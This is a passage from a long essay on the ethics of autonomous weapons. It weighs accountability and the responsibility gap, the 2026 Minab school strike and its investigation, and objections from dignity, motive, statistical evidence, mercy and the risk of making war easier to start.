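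Pierson complains that approval procedures freeze a model while conditions change, and she is right that an old model can be more dangerous than an updated one. But a retrained model is a new model, and the old one's test results do not apply to it. Armies can save some effort by running every update overnight on thousands of recorded cases, to check whether it has broken anything that used to work, and keeping field trials for whatever is new. They also need people to play the enemy, who should be free to try unusual tactics such as somersaulting or hiding under cardboard boxes.

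## Who answers for a wrongful death

After Ray Ramos's men fired on the wrong location in Khowst, he told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. A machine cannot take responsibility in this way. The fifth premise of the argument from accuracy is that giving the machine the decision sacrifices nothing else important, and critics of autonomous weapons often reply that it sacrifices accountability. Accountability can mean several things, and giving a machine the decision threatens some of them more than others.

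### Four kinds of accountability

When an army wrongly kills someone, the relatives may want an explanation of what happened, blame (a judgment that a particular person or organisation did wrong), criminal punishment, or compensation.

The families of people wrongfully killed can receive an explanation and compensation without anyone being prosecuted. The Pentagon published an investigation less than two months after the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In 1996, after Iran had brought a case at the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Nobody stood trial, and the ship's captain kept his command and later received a medal for his service.

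An army could compensate a family as easily for a killing by a machine as for one by a soldier, and it might be able to explain the machine's error better. Blame and punishment are harder to assign, because they normally require somebody who did wrong.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. If a lift falls, the blame belongs to a manufacturer who built it badly or an owner who neglected it. But software that keeps learning while in use may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted or prevented. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines or accept a responsibility gap, meaning serious harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

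Robert Sparrow applied this idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible when the aircraft does it runs roughly as follows:

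1. An army may fight only in ways that leave somebody justly responsible for each death it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, because a system that makes its own choices will sometimes do what they neither intended nor foresaw.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon chose the target and the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
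4. The machine is not responsible, because responsible agents must be open to punishment and a machine cannot suffer.
5. There is no better candidate.

Sparrow concludes that armies may not use autonomous weapons. He bases his first premise, that someone must answer for deaths in war, on respect for the enemy. He thinks an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them as vermin.

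Sparrow's argument applies only to machines with a middling degree of autonomy. If the weapon is just a complicated tool, people answer for it as they would for a missile with a faulty guidance system. If it were enough like a person to act for its own reasons, it might be able to bear blame. Sparrow expects weapons that are autonomous enough to excuse the people around them but not enough to bear the blame themselves, and he compares them to child soldiers. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because most people blame the officer who gave the child a rifle rather than conclude that nobody is responsible.

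### What a commander answers for

In a related reply, *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can be responsible for what the weapon does in the town because she controls whether it is there at all, even if she doesn't control which man it attacks. Susanne Burri, in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, also rejects the idea that the people who deploy a machine have nothing to answer for when it selects the target. On this view, a commander who knowingly uses a fallible weapon answers for the risk she takes.

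This is convincing when the risk was unreasonable, for instance if she sent a weapon into a crowded town when it had been tested only in a desert. It is less convincing when she was careful. In the example that introduced the argument from accuracy, soldiers wrongly kill 30 civilians in 1,000 engagements and the machine kills 10. A commander who sends the machine expects about ten wrongful deaths, but she has chosen the less dangerous option, and if the engagements were justified, it is hard to blame her for any of the ten. A responsibility gap is therefore most likely when the machine is accurate and people use it carefully, which is also when the argument from accuracy is strongest.

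Soldiers can also cause wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. A sniper who reasonably mistakes a farmer in a ditch for a combatant has not committed a crime, and neither has his commander. If all 30 of the soldiers' mistakes were reasonable, nobody is to blame for those deaths. The soldier can still explain himself, feel remorse and face the family, which may matter a great deal to them. But the commander can apologise for the machine's ten deaths, and someone who rejects the machine for this reason must think that 30 deaths with the shooter's apology are better than ten without it.

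In *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021), Isaac Taylor argues that a group such as an army or an arms company can bear responsibility when no single member does. Ten engineers and officers might each make a small, excusable mistake, and those mistakes together might put a dangerous weapon into a town. It then seems fair to blame the organisation, which can apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures. But nobody can imprison an army, and its members may each find shared blame easy to live with.

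Simpson and Müller dispute that somebody must be responsible for every death. Engineers build bridges to withstand storms up to a certain strength. If a worse storm destroys one, people may die although nobody did wrong, and few would conclude that towns should stop building bridges. Simpson and Müller propose a standard of reliability for weapons, under which some deaths will likewise be nobody's fault. They blame the regulator if the standard was too low, and the manufacturer if the weapon did not meet it.

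People who cross a bridge benefit from it, but a farmer benefits from an enemy's drone only if the enemy would otherwise have sent less accurate soldiers. So a responsibility gap can be acceptable, but only if fewer people actually die.

### The person nearest the machine

The bereaved may not accept that a death was nobody's fault. John Danaher, a legal scholar, argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who are harmed look for a culprit who deserves punishment and may find none when a robot caused the harm. He warns that they may punish a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. He also notes that opponents of retribution might welcome the chance to move the law away from it.

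In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if they had little control over the system. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on operators whose instruments had misled them.

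A targeting officer who has less than a minute for each target is in much the same position. Her name is on the approval, so she is easy to blame. But if the army punishes only her, the people who set the pace can impose it on her replacement.

### Criminal guilt and state liability

Killing civilians by mistake is not enough to make a soldier a war criminal. For most war crimes, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must prove intent and knowledge. For the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. Neither standard covers ordinary negligence, such as failing to notice a risk one should have noticed.

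There are good reasons not to make every mistaken killing a crime. Soldiers decide quickly and with poor information, and doing so would punish people who had tried to obey the law. It would also give units a stronger motive to hide their mistakes. Armies can still violate the law of war, but not every violation is a war crime, as the law professor Gabor Rona (2026) notes in *The Iranian School Strike*.

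Command responsibility makes a commander guilty of crimes by subordinates under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Although "should have known" is close to negligence, the rule does not close the gap in responsibility, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and a weapon cannot form the intention needed to commit one. The rule would apply if an operator recklessly released a weapon into a crowd while the commander looked away, but not if the operator used the weapon carefully and it failed.

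A state's liability does not depend on any individual's guilt. If its forces break the law of war, for example by not taking feasible precautions to verify a target, the state owes full reparation for the harm, which usually includes compensation. It makes little difference whether a person or a machine chose the target. But if the forces took every feasible precaution and the machine still killed a farmer, there may be no violation, and the state would then owe nothing. Even when the state owes reparation, the claim usually belongs to the victims' government, and the families seldom have a court that will hear them.

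As a way to close this part of the gap, the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, meaning they would have to pay even if nobody was at fault. In a 2022 article she extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks. Many countries similarly allow companies to use explosives but make them pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were.

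Strict liability would also hold an army responsible for its total number of mistakes, which an error rate does not measure. An army that lowered its error rate but made so many more strikes that it hit 40 wrong targets instead of 5 would have to pay for all 40. A rich state might still treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war. Every state would also have a financial reason to record dead civilians as combatants, so somebody outside the army would have to decide which of the dead were civilians.

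### What followed the Minab strike

People approved the attack on the school in Minab, so the case is a test of how much accountability human approval provides. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a useful comparison because it also resulted from outdated information but involved no AI.

| | Belgrade embassy, 1999 | Minab school, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A US envoy gave China a detailed account within six weeks | The Pentagon had not published its inquiry almost eight months later |
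| Blame | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six | No discipline has become public |
| Criminal punishment | None | No charges have become public |
| Compensation | $4.5 million for the injured and the families of the dead | No payment has become public |

The difference does not show that AI reduces accountability. The United States was not at war with China and wanted good relations with it, but it was still fighting Iran while American officials held back the inquiry.

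The inquiry is what the US Army calls an AR 15-6 investigation, which Just Security explains is administrative rather than criminal. It can lead to discipline, though Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* warned early on that individuals might not be sanctioned even if it found fault. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, cites officials involved in the investigation as saying that the US military's responsibility was clear to American officials within hours.

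Cohen reported in July that commanders had not ordered the standard final stage of review, in which analysts examine all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Central Command had also restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, although the information might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. A US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace that final stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

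Analysts also had reason to be cautious about volunteering an explanation. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency had lost his job after the agency's review of earlier strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's account of their success.

Members of Congress have had little success getting answers. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that Democratic senators asked in July to receive the findings within a week. The same month, Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date, according to EconoTimes.

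#### Was it a war crime?

The UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in Iran. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission considered the failure to verify the target worse than negligence. It said the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and was "acting recklessly as regards the possibility that this would happen". It also said US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. American officials have instead blamed an outdated database entry, though both explanations could be true.

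News reports differ on which crime the mission meant. AsiaOne and AP describe an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes a finding that US forces made a civilian object the target. An attack is indiscriminate if, for instance, the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective. That label is hard to reconcile with the mission's conclusion that the missiles hit the intended building, unless an attack on a building that nobody has properly checked also counts as indiscriminate.

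Lawyers disagree about how strong the case is. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepts that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but treats gross failures as evidence of intent or recklessness. It considers the failures in the Minab strike so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny that they at least accepted the risk. But a second article by Rona, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), says the mission could have done more to make its case convincing.

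The mission describes what "the US" knew, but a criminal court must find that a particular person knew it. The analyst who noticed the change at the site in 2019 did not approve the strike, as far as anyone has reported, and whoever did may not have known that the building was a school. The most likely defendants are the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date, because they knew of a risk and took it.

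But those warnings may have been about the list as a whole rather than this building. If 1 per cent of 1,000 targets were civilian sites, at least one attack would almost certainly hit civilians, though the risk in each attack was only 1 per cent. Approving the attacks could therefore seem reckless to someone who judges the whole list but not to someone who judges each attack separately. Prosecutors would have the same problem with a commander who released 1,000 autonomous weapons knowing that each had a 1 per cent chance of attacking a civilian.

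Neglect of duty would be easier to prove. *Minab revisited* (2026), on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, suggests using Article 92 of the US military code, under which prosecutors would have to show that somebody had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. State responsibility requires even less proof. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, the United States could be in breach of the law of war if its forces did not take necessary measures such as keeping their lists of protected sites current. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, partly because of staff cuts.

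#### What the families can obtain

The mission urged the United States to compensate the victims fully and called for an independent investigation and accountability for those responsible, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission's report is not legally binding, though AP notes that it could eventually be used in international courts. According to Shalev, the mission had written to Washington three times without a reply.

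Press TV's *'They never came home'* (2026) reports that families and survivors testified at a first civil hearing in Tehran in November. Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) reports that the Iranian government has also submitted evidence to courts in those countries. These cases are unlikely to succeed, because American law bars most claims over what US forces do in combat during a war, and courts elsewhere generally give foreign states immunity for the acts of their armed forces. A court in Tehran can rule against the United States but has no obvious way to make it pay.

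#### Human approval and automation

The public still does not know who approved the target at Minab, and nobody has publicly answered for it so far. Secrecy can leave the bereaved with nobody to blame even when the army has a name on file. A defender of autonomous weapons can therefore fairly object to comparing a machine that nobody answers for with an ideal officer who always answers for his decisions. The machine should be compared with real officers, whom armies do not always hold to account.

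Automation may still make matters worse, because it gives each person involved someone or something else to blame. The officer who approved a target can say that the system recommended it. The company can say that the military supplied the wrong data, and the people who maintain the database can say they expected somebody to check it before a strike. All of them may be telling the truth. People could pass responsibility around like this before AI, as the Belgrade bombing showed, but a system like Maven, which combines many sources of data, adds many more people who contributed to the decision without making it.

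Human Rights Watch (2026) wants Congress to hold a hearing on how US forces distinguish civilians from combatants, including AI's role. It also argues that forces should not base targeting decisions solely on automated recommendations. That rule would help only if somebody can later find out what else informed the decision.

### Are machines easier to examine?

A machine can be easier to examine than a person. A weapon can record what its sensors detected, how it scored the target, which threshold applied and which version of the software was running. Investigators can then run the same software on the same data with one detail changed. They might remove the long object from the roofer's shoulder, for example, and see whether the weapon would still have fired. They can't rerun a soldier's decision this way, and they may have to rely on his account, even though his memory fades and he may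 slant it to protect himself or his friends. Recorded data from the *Vincennes* showed that its crew had falsely reported the airliner to be descending.

A log does not always explain a decision. It may record that the system gave a man a score of 83, but no reason that anyone can assess. It may record that an officer clicked "accept" after 17 seconds, but not what she noticed in that time. An attack drone that explodes on its target destroys any records it has not already transmitted, and a drone without a link cannot transmit them. If engineers retrain a model every month, they need to keep each old version, or investigators will be unable to repeat its decisions.

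A log is also useless to the public if the army keeps it secret. The database entry for the Minab school, the images and the record of what Maven displayed may all still exist, but the families have learned nothing from them. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, says an inquiry should examine all available information, classified or not, about the weapon that hit the school, and lists mission records and video among the evidence.

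An army could make this easier by giving a sealed copy of every log to an inspector outside the chain of command, who would have to publish findings by a fixed date. The inspector could withhold details that would help an enemy and still say whether anyone had checked the building. The logs could also show that the army had failed to take feasible precautions, which would support a claim for compensation. They could protect the officer nearest the machine by showing how little time her superiors had given her.

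## Objections that hold at any error rate

In the earlier example, an army's soldiers wrongly kill 30 civilians in 1,000 engagements and its machine would kill 10. Some critics would refuse the machine even if both figures were certain, it had no hidden flaw and somebody would answer for every death. The South African human rights lawyer Christof Heyns told the UN in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. If delegating that power is wrong in itself, he wrote, nothing can justify using such weapons, "no matter the level of technical competence at which they operate" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2013).

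An objection rules out delegation entirely only if no number of lives saved could outweigh it. Otherwise, it just raises the number of lives the machine must save before delegation is justified. Someone who would reject the machine if it saved 20 civilians but accept it if it saved 2,000 has an objection of this second kind, even if she calls it a principle.

### Dignity

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns separates two questions. One is whether machines can target properly. He suggests a kind of Turing test, in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell whether a person or a machine chose the targets. The other is whether machines should decide who dies even if they pass. He thinks they should not, for reasons that come to this:

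1. Everyone has a right to dignity, which includes being treated as a separate and irreplaceable person. An enemy soldier keeps this right even when the law allows others to kill him.
2. Killing someone is compatible with that right only if a human being has considered whether it is necessary in the case at hand.
3. People who program or launch a fully autonomous weapon decide in advance to kill a type of person, and nobody considers the individual.
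4. The weapon therefore violates the dignity of everyone it kills, including lawful targets.

His best supporting case comes from Germany. In 2006 the constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, even though shooting it down might have saved people in the building it was heading for. One of the court's grounds was the dignity of those on board. The court put their dignity first even though they would probably have died anyway, just as a lawful target will die whether a human or a machine decides to shoot him. But the passengers differ from an enemy soldier, who is himself a threat, because they were innocent people whom the state would have killed to save others.

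Heyns also compares autonomous weapons with mandatory death sentences, which many lawyers condemn because the judge cannot consider the particular case. This comparison is weaker because a death sentence punishes a prisoner for what he did, and a court has time to consider it. Soldiers may lawfully kill an enemy soldier, whether sniper or cook, because he belongs to the enemy's forces, and they usually know nothing else about him.

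The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the law. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argues that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill, even to a machine that is measurably better at it. In his view, the law of war requires combatants to weigh the lives at stake as well as sort people correctly. He would let soldiers use the better machine as an adviser.

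The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), replies that these arguments also apply to weapons that armies have used for decades without much moral protest. A shell or a mine understands nothing, and the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, attacks any submarine it finds within range. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows no more about the people below than an officer who launches an autonomous weapon knows about its targets. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because they maim civilians for years after a war, not because a mine cannot understand death.

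Heyns could answer that somebody decided to fire the shell at a particular place and moment. But somebody also decides to launch the autonomous weapon, so the two cases differ in how much that person knows about who will be there. Heyns accepts something like this, since he requires human deliberation somewhere before the attack but not over every shot. He might even allow a machine to enter a building and kill a commander whom a person had identified, if it struck soon afterwards. His objection is therefore strongest against a drone that patrols a town all day and kills anyone who looks like a fighter.

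Potential victims may also care more about whether they are killed than about who or what kills them. If soldiers are three times as likely as the machine to kill a farmer by mistake, he should prefer the soldiers only if he thinks being killed by a machine is more than three times as bad as being killed by a soldier, and few farmers would think that.

Most of the people killed are enemy fighters, who would die either way. If each engagement kills one person, the machine saves 20 civilians and kills 1,000 people without a human having considered any of them. For someone who adds up the harms to everyone, the machine is the worse choice if being killed in this way makes a death even slightly more than 2 per cent worse. The objection can therefore hold even if the indignity adds little to the harm of each death, provided that the indignity to enemy soldiers is counted in full.

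Heller doubts that being killed by a program is worse than being killed by a person. A man under bombardment cannot tell which of them aimed the missile. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, whom Heller cites, suggests that being killed by a human could be worse, because the victim knows that his killer could have taken pity and did not. That may be true of how it feels, but Heyns could reply that people can suffer an indignity without noticing it, as the dead do when soldiers mutilate their bodies.

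When asked what he would say if fully autonomous weapons saved lives, Heyns points to torture and mass surveillance, which human rights law restricts even when they might save lives. But torture inflicts a terrible harm that the victim would otherwise escape. To treat autonomous killing the same way, one must already believe that the indignity of being killed by a machine is comparably terrible, and Heller is right that no evidence about accuracy could settle that. People who believe it have a reason to forbid delegation, while others can treat the indignity as a harm to be weighed against the lives saved.

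In many cases an army can respect dignity without many more civilian deaths. In the earlier example, a reviewer who could only refuse attacks cut the number of attacks on civilians from ten to two. Her review would also meet Asaro's demand, provided she really considered each case. Spending 20 seconds checking that the target is a man is not enough. Review is most dangerous when a ship must stop an incoming missile, but destroying a missile violates nobody's dignity because there is no one inside. The real conflict between dignity and saving lives arises when an attack on people must happen too fast for anyone to review it.

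The philosopher Leonard Kahn takes a middle position in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023). He holds that a weapon shows basic respect for dignity in a just war if it does what a responsible combatant would do. Its attacks must be militarily necessary, it must distinguish combatants from non-combatants and target only combatants, and it must keep incidental harm to a minimum. Engineers can test a weapon against these conditions. But a perfectly accurate machine might meet them without anyone thinking about the person before he dies, and that is what Heyns most wants to protect.

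### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that soldiers should kill only for good moral reasons, such as stopping an unjust attack. Because a machine has no reasons of its own, they conclude that something is wrong with its killing even if it shoots exactly the people a good soldier would shoot. Others have used Strawser's principle about unnecessary risk to defend autonomous weapons.

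"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" describes a racist who joins a just war because most of the invading army belongs to an ethnic group he hates. He follows every rule and kills only combatants, but always out of hatred. Many people would feel uneasy about sending him, and the paper argues that we should feel a similar unease about sending a machine.

The racist soldier, however, acts for a bad reason, while the machine acts for none. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin, also cited by Heller, counts the machine's freedom from racial and religious hatred as an advantage. A racist soldier would also be likely to murder prisoners when nobody was watching, and that danger is hard to forget even though the example rules it out. Suppose he would keep to the rules and make 10 errors where a decent soldier would make 30. A commander who left him at home would have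 to tell 20 families that the shooter's motives mattered more than their relatives' lives. Motive doesn't affect legality here either, since a soldier who lawfully kills an enemy combatant commits no crime by hating him.

Perhaps the commander's reasons are enough. Heller argues that an autonomous weapon makes no decisions and only carries out rules people gave it. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, call this kind of reply true but incomplete, partly because engineers train such systems on examples rather than simply programming them. A commander may have an excellent reason to launch the weapon while nobody has a reason to kill one particular man and spare the one beside him, as can also happen when a gunner shells a trench.

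In a passage that Heller quotes, proponents of this objection accept that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override it. The objection is a good reason to send a soldier instead of a machine when the two are equally accurate, but it weakens as the machine's advantage in accuracy grows.

### Killing on the odds

In a case the legal scholar Charles Nesson published in 1979, 25 prisoners are in a yard with a guard. One prisoner walks off and hides, and the other 24 kill the guard. The only witness is too far away to tell which man hid. If prosecutors charge one of the 25 at random, the chance that he is guilty is 96 per cent, but most people think a court should not convict him on that evidence. An army that fired on anyone with at least a 95 per cent chance of being a combatant would shoot all 25 men in a group if it knew that 24 were combatants but could not tell which.

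The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had described a similar puzzle for civil courts, where claimants need only show that their claim is more likely true than not. In his example, 499 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid and the other 501 sneaked in. If these numbers were enough proof, the organisers could win the ticket price from any spectator they sued, including the 499 who had paid.

Judith Thomson argues in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that these cases lack evidence with the right causal connection to the individual. If a witness sees a prisoner strike the guard, the blow caused what the witness saw, but the 24-in-25 figure would be the same whichever prisoner had hidden.

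Under Thomson's test, a picture of a man with a rocket launcher on his shoulder is individual evidence, because his carrying it caused the picture, but the fact that most men in his district are fighters is not individual evidence about him. A phone record that resembles a militant's is harder to classify, since he may have made the calls because he is a militant or because his cousin is one. The test applies equally to people and machines, so a soldier who shoots a man because "they're all fighters here" has the same poor grounds as software that does so.

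The military ethicist Shannon French, in *War and Technology*, discusses an imagined app that warns a soldier that three approaching men have a 59 per cent chance of being hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. She thinks it matters whether the app reports what the men are doing, so that the soldier can judge for himself, or labels them as hostile. A single percentage also doesn't show how much of the estimate comes from their behaviour and how much from their location.

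#### Is human judgment less statistical?

Gordon Allport denied that group rates give a delinquent's own chance of reoffending, insisting that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial". Doctors made a similar objection to the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, telling him that each patient is unique. Hill answered in 1952 that if this were so, doctors could not learn from past patients either. He wrote that they choose treatments by what they have seen work before, whether in two or three cases or twenty. Recht compares the two men and places Meehl between them, closer to Hill.

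Hill's point applies to soldiers. A soldier who sees a man crouching by a road and suspects a bomb is relying on other men he has seen or heard about, often very few. He is using a statistic too, though he has never written it down. But Hill did not show that all evidence is alike. A doctor also examines the patient in front of her, and a soldier can sometimes wait until the man stands up and see that he is holding a shoe.

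Armies have less excuse than parole boards for relying on group rates. A parole board predicts a crime that has not happened, so its file cannot contain any effects of that crime. An army usually wants to know what a man is now, and his present activities leave traces that a sensor or a sentry can look for.

Using group rates can make a man's life depend on his neighbours, though ignoring them altogether would be a mistake, as the town example showed. Suppose a blurred picture of a launcher is 15 times as likely to come from a combatant as from a civilian. In a district where 60 per cent of men are combatants, the picture implies a 96 per cent chance that the man is one. In a district where 5 per cent are, the same picture implies a 44 per cent chance. An army that requires 95 per cent certainty before it fires would kill the first man and spare the second.

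One answer is to let group rates count against an attack but never for it. The army could require the individual evidence to pass the threshold on its own, starting from even odds, and then call off the attack if the local rate brings the probability back below it. From even odds, the blurred picture gives a probability of only 94 per cent, so the army would spare both men. Some combatants in the first district would escape, but civilians there could partly protect themselves by, for instance, leaving pipes at home, even though they may have no way to leave the district.

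Arguments about statistical evidence therefore rule out certain attacks, whether a person or a machine decides on them, but do not rule out delegating the decision to a machine. They do count against any machine that gives only a score, because nobody can tell from the score whether it has met the standard.

### Mercy and refusal

The law of war allows some killing that decency forbids, and people sometimes refrain from it. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a crippled American bomber and escorted it to safety, though shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. Heyns says that an attack by people must pass both a legal test and the conscience of whoever has to carry it out, and that autonomous weapons remove the second test. He adds that people in danger can at least hope for mercy from a human enemy, even if they seldom get it.

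A harder case comes from Anzio in the Second World War, where British soldiers saw a German wandering in the spring sunshine, unaware that he was exposed, and scared him away instead of killing him. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, treats this as a humane act. The soldiers' sergeant was angry because the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant because an enemy who is spared may later kill one's own comrades.

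Heller also argues that mercy is too rare to matter much. By one figure he cites, about 90 per cent of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy in combat. Crews who bomb from high altitude never see the people they might pity. Compassion also cannot prevent mistakes, which by one estimate caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, a higher figure than Lewis's for Afghanistan.

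Hesitation can sometimes uncover a mistake. French tells of Michael Campbell, a US Marine colonel in Somalia in 1992, who was ordered to destroy three tanks near a poor settlement. As his unit approached, the turrets turned towards it, and his superiors and his men shouted for him to fire. He hesitated, without knowing quite why, and children who had been playing in the abandoned tanks climbed out of the hatches. Software that correctly recognised three hostile tanks with moving guns would probably have recommended an attack. But the pressure to shoot first came from the danger to his men, which an unmanned vehicle would have removed.

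Refusing unlawful orders matters more, because many more lives can be at stake. Purves and colleagues point out that a machine without moral judgment cannot resist an immoral order. Heller answers that engineers could program it never to attack anyone it classed as a civilian, and could require two people's permission to change that rule. He cites a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and concludes that human soldiers are far more likely to obey illegal orders than to disobey them.

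The evidence cannot support that conclusion. Massacres leave bodies to count, but a refusal may leave no trace, and nobody records orders that commanders never gave because they expected their men to refuse. Whoever orders the massacres may also control both permissions.

Replacing soldiers with machines could raise or lower the number of unlawful killings, depending on how many commanders order. Suppose soldiers carry out nine tenths of the unlawful killings their commanders order and commit 50 more on their own initiative, while machines do exactly what commanders tell them. Machines would then commit more unlawful killings than soldiers if commanders ordered more than 500, and fewer if they ordered less than 500.

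| Unlawful killings ordered | Killings by soldiers | Killings by machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,050 | 10,000 |

The machine is an improvement only if the army's leaders obey the law, and is otherwise a danger. Even the last row probably understates that danger, because a government that needs thousands of people willing to kill may never dare to give the order. The strength of this objection depends on who owns the weapon, and a state that develops one cannot be sure who will own copies of it in ten years.

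### Cold killing

Renic and Schwarz reply to the common argument that machines, unlike soldiers, don't kill out of fear or revenge. They argue that many of the worst killings in history were carried out calmly. In colonial wars and genocides, officials sorted people into a category, divided the work so that nobody felt responsible for the whole and treated the killing as a task to complete. During the Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot, measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared out women and children as well as fighters.

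Renic and Schwarz object to violence in which classifying, calculating and optimising take priority, and they think autonomous weapons always work this way. They believe such violence makes it easier to treat the targets as less than human and weakens the moral agency of the people who operate the weapons. They do not object to everything systematic in war, since the laws of war are also a system.

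This history is good evidence against the idea that removing anger makes killing safe. It is a weaker argument for keeping a person in charge, because people carried out all of those campaigns. It also applies to systems that only advise. The officers who described approving Lavender's names in seconds had formal control over each attack, and they sound much like the officials in these examples.

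A machine that kills without emotion can do harm that its error rate doesn't measure. An organisation that wants more targets can widen its definition of a combatant, as the Israeli army reportedly did. A machine that applies the new definition perfectly will have high measured accuracy even as it kills people whom the old definition protected. But soldiers who meet those people may balk at the new definition. Whether soldiers do balk is an empirical question, so evidence could strengthen or weaken this objection, and a large enough saving of lives could outweigh it.

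People may also lose the ability to judge hard cases once machines handle the easy ones. French cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who worries that handing such decisions to machines will weaken virtues such as courage and empathy. An officer who has approved 10,000 routine recommendations may have little idea what to do with the one that is wrong. Armies can partly prevent this through exercises, much as airlines make pilots practise flying without the autopilot. It would be perverse to keep people killing just to maintain their judgment about when not to kill, particularly since many of them suffer for it afterwards.

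Heller thinks that nearly all these objections rest on an idealised soldier, who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and acts on his decisions. Real soldiers are tired, biased and afraid. Renic and Schwarz accept that description within limits. But Heller compares real soldiers with machines that he expects to exist, calling it "only a matter of time" before they obey the law better than people do. French similarly objects that Arkin compares imperfect people with theoretical robots. A fair comparison would also include the commanders, because an imperfect army will write the machine's orders.

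### Deciding whether to fight

AI can also influence the decision whether to use force at all. In his 2026 article, Renic considers two traditional questions, whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success and whether a limited strike is likely to escalate. Both look like forecasting problems, and he admits that people have been very bad at them. In February 2022, for example, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

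He doubts that better forecasts would solve the problem, because somebody first has to say what success means. For Ukraine, it could be recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. In Libya in 2011, a program would surely have predicted, correctly, that NATO's coalition would win. But the country then collapsed politically, and slave markets appeared on its coast. During the Vietnam War, American leaders had plenty of statistics, including counts of enemy dead, but misjudged how long their opponents would go on fighting.

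Renic fears that leaders shown an impressive number will stop asking what the war is for. He also warns of action bias, a preference for acting over doing nothing, as when goalkeepers dive for a penalty though they might do better to stand still. These are reasons not to let the software choose goals. They are weaker reasons to refuse its forecasts, since a leader who has decided what a just peace would require still needs to know whether she is likely to get it.

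Autonomous weapons may make governments more willing to go to war, because a government that risks few of its own soldiers has less to fear from voters. Heller, who rejects the other objections, considers this the most persuasive one and thinks critics understate it, because a war that kills fewer foreign civilians is also easier to start. Unlike the objection about right reasons, this one grows stronger as the machine becomes more accurate. Heller adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, so the objection counts against modern warfare in general, but that does not make the effect any smaller. If a weapon halves the deaths in each war but its owners go to war twice as often, the total number of deaths stays the same, and an army cannot discover this by testing the weapon.

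## Machines that already make life-and-death decisions

Some machines already make life-and-death decisions on their own, and few people object. Their records show how much evidence people wanted before handing over these decisions, and how well the machines performed afterwards.
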